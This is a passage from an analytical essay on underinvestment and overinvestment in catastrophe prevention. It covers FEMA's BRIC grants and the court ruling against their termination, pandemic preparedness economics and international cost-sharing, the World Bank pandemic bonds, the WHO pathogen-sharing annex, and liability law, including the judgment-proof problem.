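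A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 80% of politicians are honest and 20% would use prevention contracts to enrich their friends. Heavy spending is worthwhile in one term out of four, and only the incumbent knows which. An honest incumbent spends heavily only when it is worthwhile, while a corrupt one always does. Of every 100 incumbents, 20 honest ones and 20 corrupt ones will spend heavily, so a heavy spender has a 50% chance of being honest, compared with 80% for an untested challenger.

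Voters should therefore replace heavy spenders. An honest incumbent who wants to stay in office will hold back on spending even when the danger is real, and voters will approve, because an incumbent who held back is at least as likely to be honest as the challenger. Waiting to see whether a disaster comes doesn't help voters much, because if none comes, the levee may have been unnecessary or the storm may not have arrived yet.

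If this is the main problem, telling voters that a dollar of prevention saves several dollars won't solve it, because they already believe that good prevention pays. They need evidence from an auditor or a published cost-benefit analysis that the specific spending being proposed is good.

The survey evidence counts somewhat against the model. Respondents rewarded the governors who raised taxes for prevention instead of suspecting them, and they rated the risk of corruption and waste as a fairly weak reason to prefer relief. But the governors were imaginary, so respondents had no money to lose if a governor steered funds to friends.

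### American disaster grants

Federal law and FEMA's own rules already allow the agency to fund only cost-effective projects. To show that a project qualifies, applicants generally have to compare the damage it would avoid over its lifetime with its cost, according to GAO, Congress's auditing agency.

The best-known estimates of how much such grants save come from the National Institute of Building Sciences, a non-profit that Congress set up. In 2005 it estimated that FEMA's mitigation grants between 1993 and 2003 saved $4 for every dollar spent. In 2019 it estimated savings of $6 per dollar for about 23 years of federal grants, with about $7 for river floods, $5 for wind and $3 for earthquakes and wildfires.

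Healy and Malhotra inferred their return from the damage that counties later suffered. The institute's researchers instead took a sample of projects and modelled the losses with and without each one, weighting every possible flood or earthquake by its probability. Besides property damage, they counted interrupted business and the monetary value of deaths and injuries. A model can include a once-in-500-years flood that hasn't happened yet, but the accuracy of its estimate depends on its assumptions about how often such floods come and how well the project would work. Both methods put the average return well above $1, which is encouraging because they are so different, but neither shows what the next project would return.

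The largest of these programmes is Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC), which FEMA started in 2020. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC)* (2026), communities asked for $15.7 billion over four years, when $4.8 billion was available. These requests suggest strong local demand for prevention, but the Samaritan's dilemma also predicts them, since a town will want almost any project if the federal government pays most of the bill.

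In April 2025 FEMA announced that it was ending BRIC. It had cancelled that year's round of grants and said it would not pay for projects it had selected but not yet formally awarded. FEMA called the programme wasteful, an accusation that voters in Gailmard and Patty's model can't check. Some of the money was to go back to the Treasury. FEMA also tried to move about $4 billion into the disaster relief fund.

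Twenty states sued in July. FEMA's acting head then told the court that the agency "has not ended the BRIC program, contrary to publicity otherwise". The judge didn't accept this. In December, Stearns (2025), in *Memorandum and Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment*, found the termination unlawful on three grounds:

- After Hurricane Katrina, Congress had barred anyone from substantially reducing FEMA's functions without a new law, and reducing future damage is one of those functions.
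- Moving the money to relief grants would break a 2024 law against shifting funds between grant programmes.
- FEMA had failed to provide the minimum sums that Congress required for each state and each year.

The ruling didn't require FEMA to fund any particular project, and it allowed the agency to replace BRIC with another mitigation programme later. In March 2026, after the states complained that little had happened, the judge gave FEMA 21 days to open a new round of grants. FEMA then offered $1 billion for two years combined. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) have since objected that the new round has requirements unrelated to disasters, such as submitting résumés.

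The case suggests that a legislature can protect prevention from short-term politics by writing minimum funding into law, although this protection works slowly. *When Federal Resilience Grants Disappear* (Brey, 2026) describes communities scaling back projects they had planned for years, and Washington State alone had about two dozen projects, worth more than $150 million, whose future was uncertain.

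Prevention can also stall after Congress approves the money. By March 2026 FEMA had formally committed only 22% of the $4.6 billion it had awarded or selected, and only about half of the money for projects selected in the first year. The cancellation doesn't explain all of this delay. Bureaucracy Times' *GAO Measured the Delay; A Judge Had Already Called It Illegal* (2026), an account of an October 2026 audit, reports that FEMA had closed out just 37 projects by March 2025, before it cancelled anything.

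### When fear leads to overspending

The same psychology can produce too much prevention. Sunstein argues that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and hardly notice how likely it is. He calls this probability neglect. In one experiment he relies on, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The median was $7 for a 1% chance of the shock and $10 for a 99% chance. For the same chances of a $20 fine, the medians were $1 and $18. A lawmaker who responds to such public fear would spend almost as much on a remote danger as on a near-certain one.

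The most detailed case for overspending concerns terrorism. In 2011 the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart examined the extra $75 billion or so a year that the United States was spending on domestic security after September 11. They assumed that the extra measures cut the risk of an attack, or the losses from one, by 45%. For attacks that would each cause about $100 million in damage, like the failed car bomb in Times Square in 2010, the break-even number is:

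$75 billion ÷ (0.45 × $100 million) = 1,667 attacks a year

Without the extra spending, more than four such attacks would have had to succeed every day. No evidence suggests anything like that number.

The result depends heavily on the size of the attack. For the spending to break even, attacks costing $200 billion each, roughly the scale of September 11, would have to happen about every 14 months without it. Nuclear attacks costing $5 trillion each would have to happen once every 30 years. Martin and Pindyck's illustrative rate for nuclear terrorism, 4% a year, is slightly higher. But nobody has shown that most of the $75 billion did anything against nuclear weapons, and Mueller considers such an attack far less likely than Martin and Pindyck assume.

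Mueller and Stewart's figures for individual measures are more persuasive because they don't depend on an assumption about the worst attack. They estimated that stronger cockpit doors cost about $800,000 for each life saved, and armed air marshals about $180 million. The same public fear led to spending on both, although the doors are well worth the money and the marshals are far too expensive even with a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $12 million.

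Healy and Malhotra accept that their theory doesn't predict underspending everywhere. They mention that governments may spend too much on airport security, a form of prevention that voters can see. Hurricane Katrina is a different kind of exception. The government paid out more than $94.8 billion in relief, but the president's party still lost heavily in the next two elections. Voters seem to have remembered the botched early response more than the money that followed.

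Governments are most likely to neglect a hazard when it is out of the news and most likely to overreact when it has just caused televised deaths, so the evidence doesn't support a general rule that they neglect prevention.

As Parson pointed out, a small prevention budget may also mean only that little is worth buying. That explanation doesn't fit American floods and storms, because communities have proposed far more projects than FEMA could fund, and the funded projects seem to have returned several times their cost. Hazards that have never struck usually have no comparable list of costed projects, so it is very hard to tell from the size of the budget whether anyone is neglecting them.

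## Pandemic preparedness and the cost-sharing problem between countries

Pandemics are a better test of the underinvestment claim than most catastrophes because they have struck often enough for researchers to estimate their frequency, and economists have costed specific measures against them. They also raise the problem of how countries should share the cost of prevention. Unlike a levee, which protects the town behind it, a laboratory that detects a new virus early protects people in every country the virus would have reached.

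Chinese authorities kept the SARS outbreak of 2003 secret, and within weeks the disease had spread around the world. The economist Scott Barrett points out in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that China had no legal duty to report the outbreak. The international rules then covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever.

Nobody can tax governments to pay for a public good the way a government taxes its citizens, so any agreement between countries has to be one they want to keep. Barrett argues that the difficulty of reaching such an agreement depends on how the countries' efforts combine.

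### When total effort counts

Suppose two identical countries can pay for vaccine factories that would serve both of them in a pandemic. Each extra $1 billion saves less than the one before:

| Spending by both countries | Saved in each country | Saved in both together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First $1 billion | $2.0 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Second | $1.6 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Third | $1.2 billion | $2.4 billion |
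| Fourth | $0.8 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Fifth | $0.6 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Sixth | $0.4 billion | $0.8 billion |

Together the two countries should spend $5 billion. But neither will pay for the fourth billion, because each would get back only $0.8 billion from it, so total spending stops at $3 billion. If one country has already paid the $3 billion, the other has no reason to pay anything.

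The two countries could agree to pay $2.5 billion each, which would leave each $3.7 billion better off. But if one keeps its promise, the other can cut its payment to $0.5 billion and come out $4.3 billion ahead, so the agreement needs a penalty for cheating. With two countries, each can threaten to stop paying if the other does. Barrett argues that this threat becomes less believable as more countries join, because those that stopped paying to punish one cheat would lose more themselves.

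### When the weakest participant decides

Eradicating a disease requires every country to eliminate it, so the country that does the least determines the result. Containing a new virus is similar, since an outbreak that one country misses can reach all the others.

Suppose a rich and a poor country each need to spend $1 billion on disease surveillance, and the money achieves nothing unless both spend it. Success is worth $5 billion to the rich country and $0.6 billion to the poor one. The poor country won't spend $1 billion to gain $0.6 billion, and if it doesn't spend the money, the rich country's spending is wasted. But if the rich country pays half of the poor country's bill, the poor country has a net gain of $0.1 billion and the rich one a net gain of $3.5 billion. The rich country therefore benefits from paying the subsidy even if it cares only about its own citizens.

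International aid paid for part of the campaign against smallpox, which still killed 1.5 to 2 million people in 1967. Barrett cites estimates that eradication saved the world $1.35 billion a year, for $98 million in international aid. At a 3% discount rate, the benefits were 459 times the aid. The affected countries also covered about two-thirds of the cost within their borders, and including their spending lowers the ratio to about 150.

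The United States alone gained $150 million a year, mostly because it no longer had to vaccinate its own people. At the same discount rate, those gains were worth about 50 times the entire aid bill. Yet Barrett calls the voluntary contributions "miserly", and the campaign nearly failed. Every rich country gains when the weakest one gets help, whoever pays, so donors face the same temptation as the two countries with the vaccine factories.

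In practice, containment depends less on the weakest country than eradication does, because a country can still slow a virus at its own borders and treat its own patients. Governments therefore have a reason to favour measures that mainly protect their own citizens. In defence against bioterrorism, for example, Barrett expects countries to spend too little on preventing attacks and more on stockpiling vaccines.

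### When the single best effort is enough

Once one country discovers a vaccine, every country can use it. Researchers in the United States developed the polio vaccines with money from a private American foundation, and the world has used them ever since. A country will often pay for such a discovery alone if its own benefit exceeds the whole cost. That condition is usually not met for tropical diseases, which rarely affect rich countries.

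Companies developed COVID-19 vaccines at record speed, but it took about two years from the detection of the virus to produce enough for 70% of the world's population. Most of the delay came from expanding production. Even when the best research effort yields a vaccine quickly, the number of doses depends on the combined capacity of all countries' factories.

### What pandemics cost in an average year

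In *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) estimate that the world's expected loss from future pandemics is $712 billion a year. They start from Marani and colleagues' record of epidemics since 1600. They use the full record to estimate how common large epidemics are compared with small ones, and the last 20 years to estimate how often epidemics of any size now start. Combining the two, they estimate about a 1% chance each year of a pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19.

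They then put a price on three kinds of loss:

- **Deaths** make up 73% of the total, using a worldwide value of a statistical life (VSL) of $1.3 million.
- **Lost output** makes up 16%. They estimate it from a curve fitted to just five outbreaks: the 1918 flu, SARS, Ebola, Zika and COVID-19.
- **Lost schooling** makes up 11%. They assume that it rises in proportion to lost output, at the ratio seen in COVID-19.

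The $712 billion is a constant yearly sum equivalent to losses that grow as the world gets richer. At their 4% discount rate and 1.6% growth rate, the expected loss in the first year is about $427 billion. That corresponds to roughly 240,000 deaths a year on average, although most years would have far fewer.

Because epidemics have such a fat tail, the average depends on a cap, which Glennerster and colleagues set at the highest credible death rate for the 1918 flu, about 1.8% of the world's population a year. By their formula, pandemics at least as deadly as COVID-19 account for nearly nine-tenths of expected deaths. Changing one assumption at a time gives a wide range:

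| Assumption changed | Expected loss per year |
| --- | --- |
| None | $712 billion |
| Pandemics half as frequent | $356 billion |
| Cap on severity halved | $494 billion |
| No cap short of human extinction | $1.5 trillion |
| Discount rate of 2% instead of 4% | $2.1 trillion |

The 1% figure is also a little high for a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19. The formula gives a 1% annual chance for a pandemic that kills about 7.6 million people over three years, which is close to the bottom of the paper's range of 7 to 13 million excess deaths. At 13 million deaths, the chance is about 1 in 150 a year.

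There is good evidence that the expected loss is hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but not for any single figure in that range. Earlier slides by the same economists, *The Value of Pandemic Preparedness* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan 2022), put it at $800 billion. Victoria Fan, Dean Jamison and Lawrence Summers had already estimated the cost of flu pandemics alone at about $500 billion a year. These estimates are fairly close, but they are not independent because they all rely on the same few severe pandemics.

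### Building vaccine factories in advance

Glennerster and colleagues also analyse a programme that would cost $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards. It would add enough capacity to make 24 billion courses of vaccine a year, so that 70% of the world could be vaccinated within six months of a vaccine's approval. They estimate that the programme would reach the 70% target about seven months sooner than waiting for the next serious pandemic and then building as fast as possible.

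In present values, the programme costs $35 billion more than waiting and brings $539 billion more in benefits, for a net gain of $504 billion. The paper also gives results for smaller and larger programmes, so it is possible to test the margin, which Posner's method could not do:

| Extra courses per year | Initial cost | Net gain over waiting | Net gain per extra initial dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
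| 12 billion | $30 billion | $303 billion | $10.10 |
| 24 billion | $60 billion | $504 billion | $6.70 |
| 45 billion | $113 billion | $705 billion | $3.80 |

Returns fall as the programme grows, but even the largest expansion is worth far more than it costs.

The least believable assumption is that renting out the factories between pandemics would recover 70% of their cost. The programme could make about three courses a year for every person on Earth, and it is hard to see who would rent that much capacity. But the conclusion holds even with no rental income. By the paper's cost formula, the extra cost would then rise from $35 billion to about $138 billion, which is still only a quarter of the extra benefit.

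Other assumptions matter more. Vaccines are assumed to prevent half of the harm that remains after treatments and other measures. If they prevented only 30%, the net gain would fall to $288 billion. The programme would become a bad investment only if that share fell to 3%, or if pandemics were 20 times rarer than estimated. These tests change one assumption at a time, and they can't show whether factories built today would suit an unknown virus. Reserve capacity can also fail, as it did during COVID-19, when contamination spoiled production at Emergent BioSolutions, an American company that the government had paid to keep factories ready.

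Private companies are unlikely to build this capacity themselves. COVID-19 vaccines sold for $6 to $40 a dose, while one estimate put the social value of the capacity to make one more course a year at $5,800 in early 2021. A fixed price also gives a manufacturer little reason to deliver sooner. *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, a later chapter by Glennerster, Che and colleagues, makes the same case for public incentives to deliver quickly and build spare capacity.

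Free riding between countries explains only part of the shortfall. A country with its own factories competes less for scarce doses and can later supply others, so some of the benefit goes abroad. But Glennerster and colleagues calculate that the United States would gain $61 billion by acting alone, and Brazil $15 billion. The American share of the programme, divided by population, would cost only about $2.5 billion up front. If those figures are even roughly right, the main obstacle for the United States is domestic, because voters seldom notice prevention.

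### Stopping viruses before they reach people

Other researchers want to prevent viruses from passing from animals to people. In 2022 Aaron Bernstein and colleagues proposed closer monitoring of viruses in wildlife, tighter control of the wildlife trade and less deforestation. They estimated that this would cost about $20 billion a year, around a twentieth of their lowest estimate for the value of the lives lost to such viruses each year.

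A commenter in the forum thread *Papers on the cost effectiveness / ROI of pandemic preparedness interventions?* (freedomandutility 2023) concluded from this that the measures would save lives about as cheaply as the best global health charities. That would be true only if the measures prevented every death, because the comparison is with the total loss.

The loss estimate is also very high. Bernstein and colleagues' lowest VSL was about $107,000, so their ratio implies between 3 and 4 million deaths a year, more than ten times the number implied by Glennerster and colleagues. With Glennerster and colleagues' lower death estimate and higher VSL, spending $20 billion a year would break even if it cut pandemic losses by about 3%. A reduction of that size seems achievable, but nobody has measured how much the spending would reduce losses.

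Some of the measures are much cheaper than others. In earlier work, the group estimated that closing China's wildlife farms would cost $19 billion, while reducing the spread of viruses from livestock would cost $476 million to $842 million. The livestock measures could therefore be worth funding even if the whole package were not.

### The $16 trillion estimate for the United States

In October 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. Lost output made up $7.6 trillion and early deaths $4.4 trillion, with the rest coming from lasting damage to physical and mental health. Shulman and Thornley use the total to work out what a lower risk is worth:

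0.2% × $16 trillion = $32 billion a year

The country should therefore be willing to spend up to $32 billion a year to cut the yearly risk of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points. With a baseline risk of 1% a year, that cut would prevent one in five such pandemics.

The $16 trillion estimate has errors in both directions. It is based on 625,000 deaths, but the confirmed American toll has passed 1.2 million, which would add about $4 trillion at the same value per life. But the economy also recovered much faster than forecasters expected in 2020, so the figure for lost output is too high. The total is still a reasonable rough estimate for one country and one pandemic.

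Shulman and Thornley call the 0.2-point cut "easily achievable", but it is a guess, because they don't estimate the effect of each measure. The pandemic measures they list would cost about $30 billion a year, which even a cut of 0.18 points wouldn't cover. Over 40% of the money would go to the Nucleic Acid Observatory, their proposed network for monitoring wastewater. The rest is mostly a package that the Biden administration requested in its 2023 budget, at $88.2 billion over five years. That package would break even with a cut of 0.11 points. Both break-even calculations count only American losses from pandemics like COVID-19, so they leave out the benefits to other countries and the protection against worse diseases.

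### What governments have spent

Congress did not fund the $88.2 billion request. In 2024 it provided roughly $3 billion in regular appropriations for the main federal programmes that develop and stockpile vaccines and treatments, about a sixth of the annual amount requested.

In May 2025 the government cancelled contracts worth up to $766 million for Moderna to develop vaccines against bird flu and other potential pandemic flu strains. In August it said it would wind down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. argued that such vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections and that other types deserved the money. Glennerster and colleagues considered mRNA particularly useful in a pandemic because manufacturers can expand production quickly, though they also wanted to fund other types in case it failed. Their results suggest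 that the country should be adding capacity of several kinds, although cancelling work on one technology isn't necessarily underinvestment if the money goes to something better.

Rich countries have also been slow to subsidise the weakest participants. The Pandemic Fund, which donors set up at the World Bank in 2022, gives poorer countries grants for surveillance, laboratories and health workers. It awarded $885 million in its first two rounds, which ended in 2024. The World Bank and the World Health Organization had estimated that poorer countries needed another $10.5 billion a year from abroad. The grants covered only a few percent of that estimated need, although the estimate lists costs without showing what each item would achieve.

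Aid has since become scarcer. The United States closed its main aid agency in 2025 and left the WHO in January 2026. *Financial Boost For Global Health On Sidelines Of UN General Assembly* (Cullinan, 2026) reports several large new pledges that September, and Britain promised up to £100 million to CEPI, an international fund for vaccines against epidemic diseases. But *Development Banks To Become 'Major Funding Source' As Aid Recedes* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) describes a sharp fall in health aid between governments and an expected shift to lending by development banks.

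Loans are a poor substitute for grants when most of the benefit goes abroad. The poor country in the surveillance example would still have to repay $1 billion for something worth $0.6 billion to it. A loan solves the problem only if the lender charges so little that part of the loan is effectively a gift.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The World Bank also tried to raise money for outbreaks from private investors. In 2017 it sold $320 million of pandemic bonds. Investors received high interest, paid for largely by Germany and Japan, but would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met set conditions. The Bank would then pass that money to poor countries. Separate contracts with investors raised the total cover to $425 million.

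The bonds came in two classes. The safer $225 million paid 6.5 percentage points above a standard interest rate, and the riskier $95 million paid 11.1 points above it. For a coronavirus, the main conditions for a payment were:

- At least 12 weeks had passed since the start of the outbreak.
- At least 250 people had died in the countries covered, or 2,500 for the safer class to pay.
- At least 20 people had died in each of two or more countries.
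- The number of cases was still growing fast enough.

COVID-19 passed the 12-week mark in late March 2020, and the firm that checked the data confirmed in mid-April that it had met the remaining conditions. The facility paid out about $196 million to 64 of the world's poorest countries, roughly $3 million each. Holders of the riskier bonds lost all their principal, and holders of the safer ones lost about a sixth.

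Critics had attacked the design before COVID-19. An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people but never triggered the bonds, because very few people died in a second country. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, argued in Nature in 2019 that the scheme waited for outbreaks to grow large, although money does the most good early. Delay matters because an outbreak that grows by 10% a day becomes about 3,000 times larger in 12 weeks.

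Defenders answered that the bonds paid out as their contracts specified. They gave poor countries money they didn't have to repay, when every donor was under pressure. The bonds also paid out more than they had cost the donors. The extra interest came to about $25 million a year, or some $70 million by April 2020, and bondholders then lost about $133 million. But one early payout is weak evidence of whether the price was fair, since the donors would have paid the same interest if no pandemic had come.

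The Bank dropped its plans for a second round of bonds in 2020. The critics had the stronger argument on timing, because the bonds' conditions prevented payouts while containment was still cheap. Looser conditions would have brought earlier payments, but investors would have demanded more interest. Even a well-designed bond would mainly have paid for responding to outbreaks, and poor countries would still have needed grants to detect them.

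### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

COVID-19 also led governments to negotiate a treaty. The WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 but postponed its hardest part, an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them. The agreement can't take effect without the annex (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*), because countries can't begin to ratify it until they have adopted the annex. Sixty countries must then ratify it.

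The annex is meant to give countries an incentive to share dangerous viruses quickly. A country that does so helps others develop tests and vaccines, but it may face travel bans and be among the last to receive those products. Under the agreement, manufacturers that join the system would aim to offer the WHO 20% of their output of pandemic vaccines, treatments and tests, at least half of it as a donation. Pakistan's negotiator argued in November 2026 that countries will share quickly and confidently when they can see what they will get in return.

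Others doubt that countries have much to bargain with, because manufacturers may be able to get a virus's genetic sequence anyway. Strict conditions on access could also delay the research the system is supposed to speed up. Pakistan replied that finding a sequence somewhere isn't the same as having timely, lawful and traceable access to it.

*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the two competing designs that negotiators had by July 2026, the African countries' "federated" model and the European Union's "hybrid" model. Both include a WHO-coordinated laboratory network and binding contracts with users. They differ on who holds the samples and data, and on when a manufacturer starts to owe something in return. Under the African model, samples and data would stay with countries or regions, and manufacturers would have to sign contracts before gaining access. *WHO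 Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September governments were still discussing the definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential".

WHO member states missed their original deadline of May 2026 for finishing the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. In September 2026, world leaders met at the United Nations to adopt a declaration on pandemics. Its July draft, the United Nations' *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), called the world "still insufficiently prepared" and urged a timely end to the annex talks. Another round of those talks finished on 13 November without an agreed text.

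Even a finished annex would bind only the countries that ratify it, and the United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, has left the WHO. The planned contracts might partly reduce this problem, because an American company could sign one with the WHO even if its government stayed out. Whether enough companies would sign depends on how much they need the access the annex would control.

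## What liability law can and cannot deter

A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent that harm. Liability seems a good alternative to public spending on prevention because it doesn't depend on voters noticing a levee or governments agreeing on a treaty. In theory, it can lead a company to take exactly the right precautions, provided the company can pay for the harm, but few companies could pay for a catastrophe.

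### How damages lead to the right level of care

Suppose a leak from a chemical warehouse would do $100 million of harm to its neighbours. The owner can spend up to $3 million a year on safety:

| Yearly spending on safety | Yearly chance of a leak | Expected harm | Spending plus expected harm | Owner's expected cost under negligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | 5% | $5.0 million | $5.0 million | $5.0 million |
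| $1 million | 3% | $3.0 million | $4.0 million | $4.0 million |
| $2 million | 1.5% | $1.5 million | $3.5 million | $2.0 million |
| $3 million | 1% | $1.0 million | $4.0 million | $3.0 million |

Society does best when the owner spends $2 million. Under strict liability, the owner must pay for any harm they cause, even if they were careful. The owner therefore bears the full cost in the fourth column and chooses to spend $2 million. Under the negligence rule, the owner pays for harm only if they took less care than the court's standard requires. If the standard is $2 million, an owner who meets it owes nothing, and spending more or less would leave the owner worse off. Both rules therefore lead to the same level of care. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) credits this result to a 1973 paper by John Brown. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, developed much of the rest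 of the theory.

A negligence court has to decide which precautions a careful owner would have taken. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test. A defendant is negligent after skipping a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of injury, P, multiplied by the loss, L:

B < P × L

As with the levees, the test gives the right answer only at the margin:

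extra cost of care < fall in probability × loss

If the warehouse owner spent a third million dollars on safety, the chance of a leak would fall by half a percentage point. That reduction is worth only $500,000, so not spending the money isn't negligent.

### Negligence, strict liability and how much of an activity people do

Negligence and strict liability differ in how much dangerous activity they allow. Suppose the warehouse earns $3 million a year before safety costs. Under negligence, the owner spends $2 million on safety, keeps $1 million and stays open, although the neighbours still face $1.5 million of expected harm a year. Society would be $500,000 a year better off without the warehouse. Under strict liability, the owner would also bear the expected harm, lose $500,000 a year and close.

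Shavell first worked out this difference in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). In *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, Weil makes it the first of three objections to the Hand formula. Even a court that applies the formula perfectly lets people impose reasonable risks on others without paying for them, so people do too much of whatever creates those risks.

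Strict liability is also easier for courts to apply, because they need to measure only the harm. Under negligence, they must also determine how much care the owner took and how much was worth taking. The negligence standard therefore leaves out any care that courts can't observe, such as how closely the night shift watches the gauges. With a new technology, this could be most of the care that matters, because outsiders don't yet know what good practice looks like.

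The main argument against strict liability in this model is that victims who expect full compensation have less reason to keep out of danger. This matters for pedestrians, who can choose how far to walk beside traffic, but hardly at all in a pandemic or a nuclear war, where victims can do little to avoid harm. The theory therefore supports strict liability for catastrophic risks.

American courts mostly use negligence, and generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, such as blasting. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell agrees that the activity should be dangerous but rejects the requirement that it be uncommon, because this exempts common activities like hunting and construction however dangerous they are. Under that requirement, strict liability could also stop applying to a hazardous new technology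 once its use became common.

### Companies that cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court could award, and damages beyond its assets don't deter it. In Shavell's example in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000.

The gap is far larger for a catastrophe. Suppose a firm with $10 billion in assets runs a 0.1% yearly risk of causing $1 trillion of harm:

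0.1% × $1 trillion = $1 billion of expected harm a year

0.1% × $10 billion = $10 million, the most the firm can expect to pay

A precaution that costs $100 million a year would halve the risk, saving society $500 million a year but the firm only $5 million, so the firm doesn't buy it. The firm will also continue the activity for any profit above $10 million a year. Even with the precaution, the activity would have to be worth at least $600 million a year to justify the cost of the precaution and the remaining risk.

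The firm would need $200 billion in assets before the precaution paid for itself under strict liability, but only $100 billion under negligence, because a firm that had taken the precaution would owe nothing if a disaster still happened. With $10 billion, the firm skips the precaution under both rules. Shavell finds that negligence induces care at lower asset levels than strict liability does, because taking care removes the injurer's liability. MacMinn's *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (2002) reaches the opposite ranking in a model where care costs money instead of requiring effort. In this example, taking the $100 million out of assets that victims might otherwise have claimed barely changes the result, so the ranking seems to depend on other details of the model.

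A firm that can pay for only a small fraction of the harm it might cause may still spend a larger fraction of the right amount on safety. If each 1% increase in safety spending cut the risk by about 1%, a firm able to pay a hundredth of the harm would spend about a tenth of the right amount, and the risk would be about ten times what it should be.

Such a firm has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. Full coverage would cost about $1 billion a year, and 99% of that would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

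### Other reasons a company may not pay

A rich company can also escape paying if nobody catches it. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, note that economists had often treated injurers who can't pay and injurers who aren't caught as one problem. The two problems need different remedies, because higher damages can make up for a low chance of getting caught but have no effect on a company that is already bankrupt.

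Causation is often the hardest part of a claim to prove. A civil court usually holds a defendant liable only if the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose that after each of several outbreaks, the evidence gives a 40% chance that the virus came from a laboratory and a 60% chance that it came from animals. The laboratories never pay, although they probably caused two in five of the outbreaks. Under proportional liability, each would pay 40% of the harm, which gives the right incentive on average if the court's probabilities are accurate. *Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar 1997) reviews the case for each rule.

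Some harms, such as cancers from radiation or chemicals, appear decades after exposure. If a company has a 2% chance of closing each year, it has about a 55% chance of surviving thirty years. By then witnesses may have died, and the legal deadline for suing may have passed.

Victims may also have too little reason to sue. In an example from Shavell, an injurer is certain to cause $100 of harm without a $1 precaution, which would cut the chance of harm to 1%. Suing would cost the victim $200, so the victim doesn't sue and the injurer doesn't take the precaution. The threat of a lawsuit would lead the injurer to take it, and the total expected cost, including legal fees, would fall from $100 to $4. Class actions, in which many victims share one lawsuit, reduce this problem for harms that affect many people a little.

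As Wiener noted, lawsuits can't deter a disaster that would leave no courts to hear them. Executives who would die in it have some reason to be careful, but they would weigh the profits against their own lives and leave out everyone else's.

Bankruptcy law can shrink the amount at stake further. Shareholders lose at most what they invested, and secured lenders usually collect before accident victims do. If the $10 billion firm has pledged $8 billion of its assets to lenders, its expected payment to victims falls from $10 million a year to $2 million. A company can also put its most dangerous work into a subsidiary that owns very little.

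Finally, managers make the decisions, and their interests differ from the company's. The precaution lowers profits every year, while a manager who stays for five years has only about a 0.5% chance of being there when the disaster happens. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) adds that overconfidence and hopes of a government bailout weaken liability. Trout recommends insurance as a remedy and works for a company that underwrites AI risks, but economists had identified most of these problems long before the paper.

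### Requiring assets or insurance

One remedy is to bar firms with too few assets from the activity, because they have the least to lose and would take the least care. In the example, a minimum asset requirement of $200 billion would leave only firms that buy the precaution.

The rule also shuts out some firms that ought to operate. Shavell describes a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of losses but has expected losses of only about $100,000. A $2 million minimum would exclude owners who could easily cover the expected losses. For this reason, *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) shows that the best minimum is always lower than the possible harm. The rule works if regulators can verify a firm's assets and stop the owners from moving them, and if the possible harm isn't far beyond what serious firms own. For a possible harm of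 $1 trillion, it would exclude nearly every firm, and the disaster itself might wipe out much of the wealth of any firm that qualified.

Compulsory insurance excludes fewer people than a minimum asset requirement. In another of Shavell's examples, an activity has a 10% chance of causing a harm of 100, so only people who gain more than 10 from it should take part. A third of people gain 15 and the rest gain 5. Requiring assets of 50 deters everyone who gains only 5, because each expects to pay at least 5 in damages. But it also bars people who gain 15 and own less than 50. With compulsory full insurance, they can take part if they can afford the premium of 10.

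Insurance can also improve care. The $10 billion firm's premium for full cover would be about $1 billion a year without the precaution and about $500 million with it, so the firm would gain by spending $100 million on the precaution. This works only if the insurer can check that the precaution is in place and price it correctly. If the insurer can't, the premium is the same either way, and the firm may take less care than it would without insurance. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility worth $200 million that the law requires to carry $1 billion of cover. The utility might skip safety inspections that it would have paid for if uninsured, to protect its own $200 million.

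The insurer must also be able to pay. An insurer that promises $1 trillion but owns only $50 billion is itself judgment-proof, and has little reason to care about losses beyond $50 billion. Nuclear liability laws, for example, require operators to carry insurance only up to a fixed sum.

### Making lenders and parent companies pay

Courts or legislatures can extend liability to a richer party that has influence over the injurer, such as a parent company or a bank. If the $10 billion firm belonged to a group with $300 billion in assets, the precaution would save the group $150 million a year in expected damages, and the group would order the firm to buy it.

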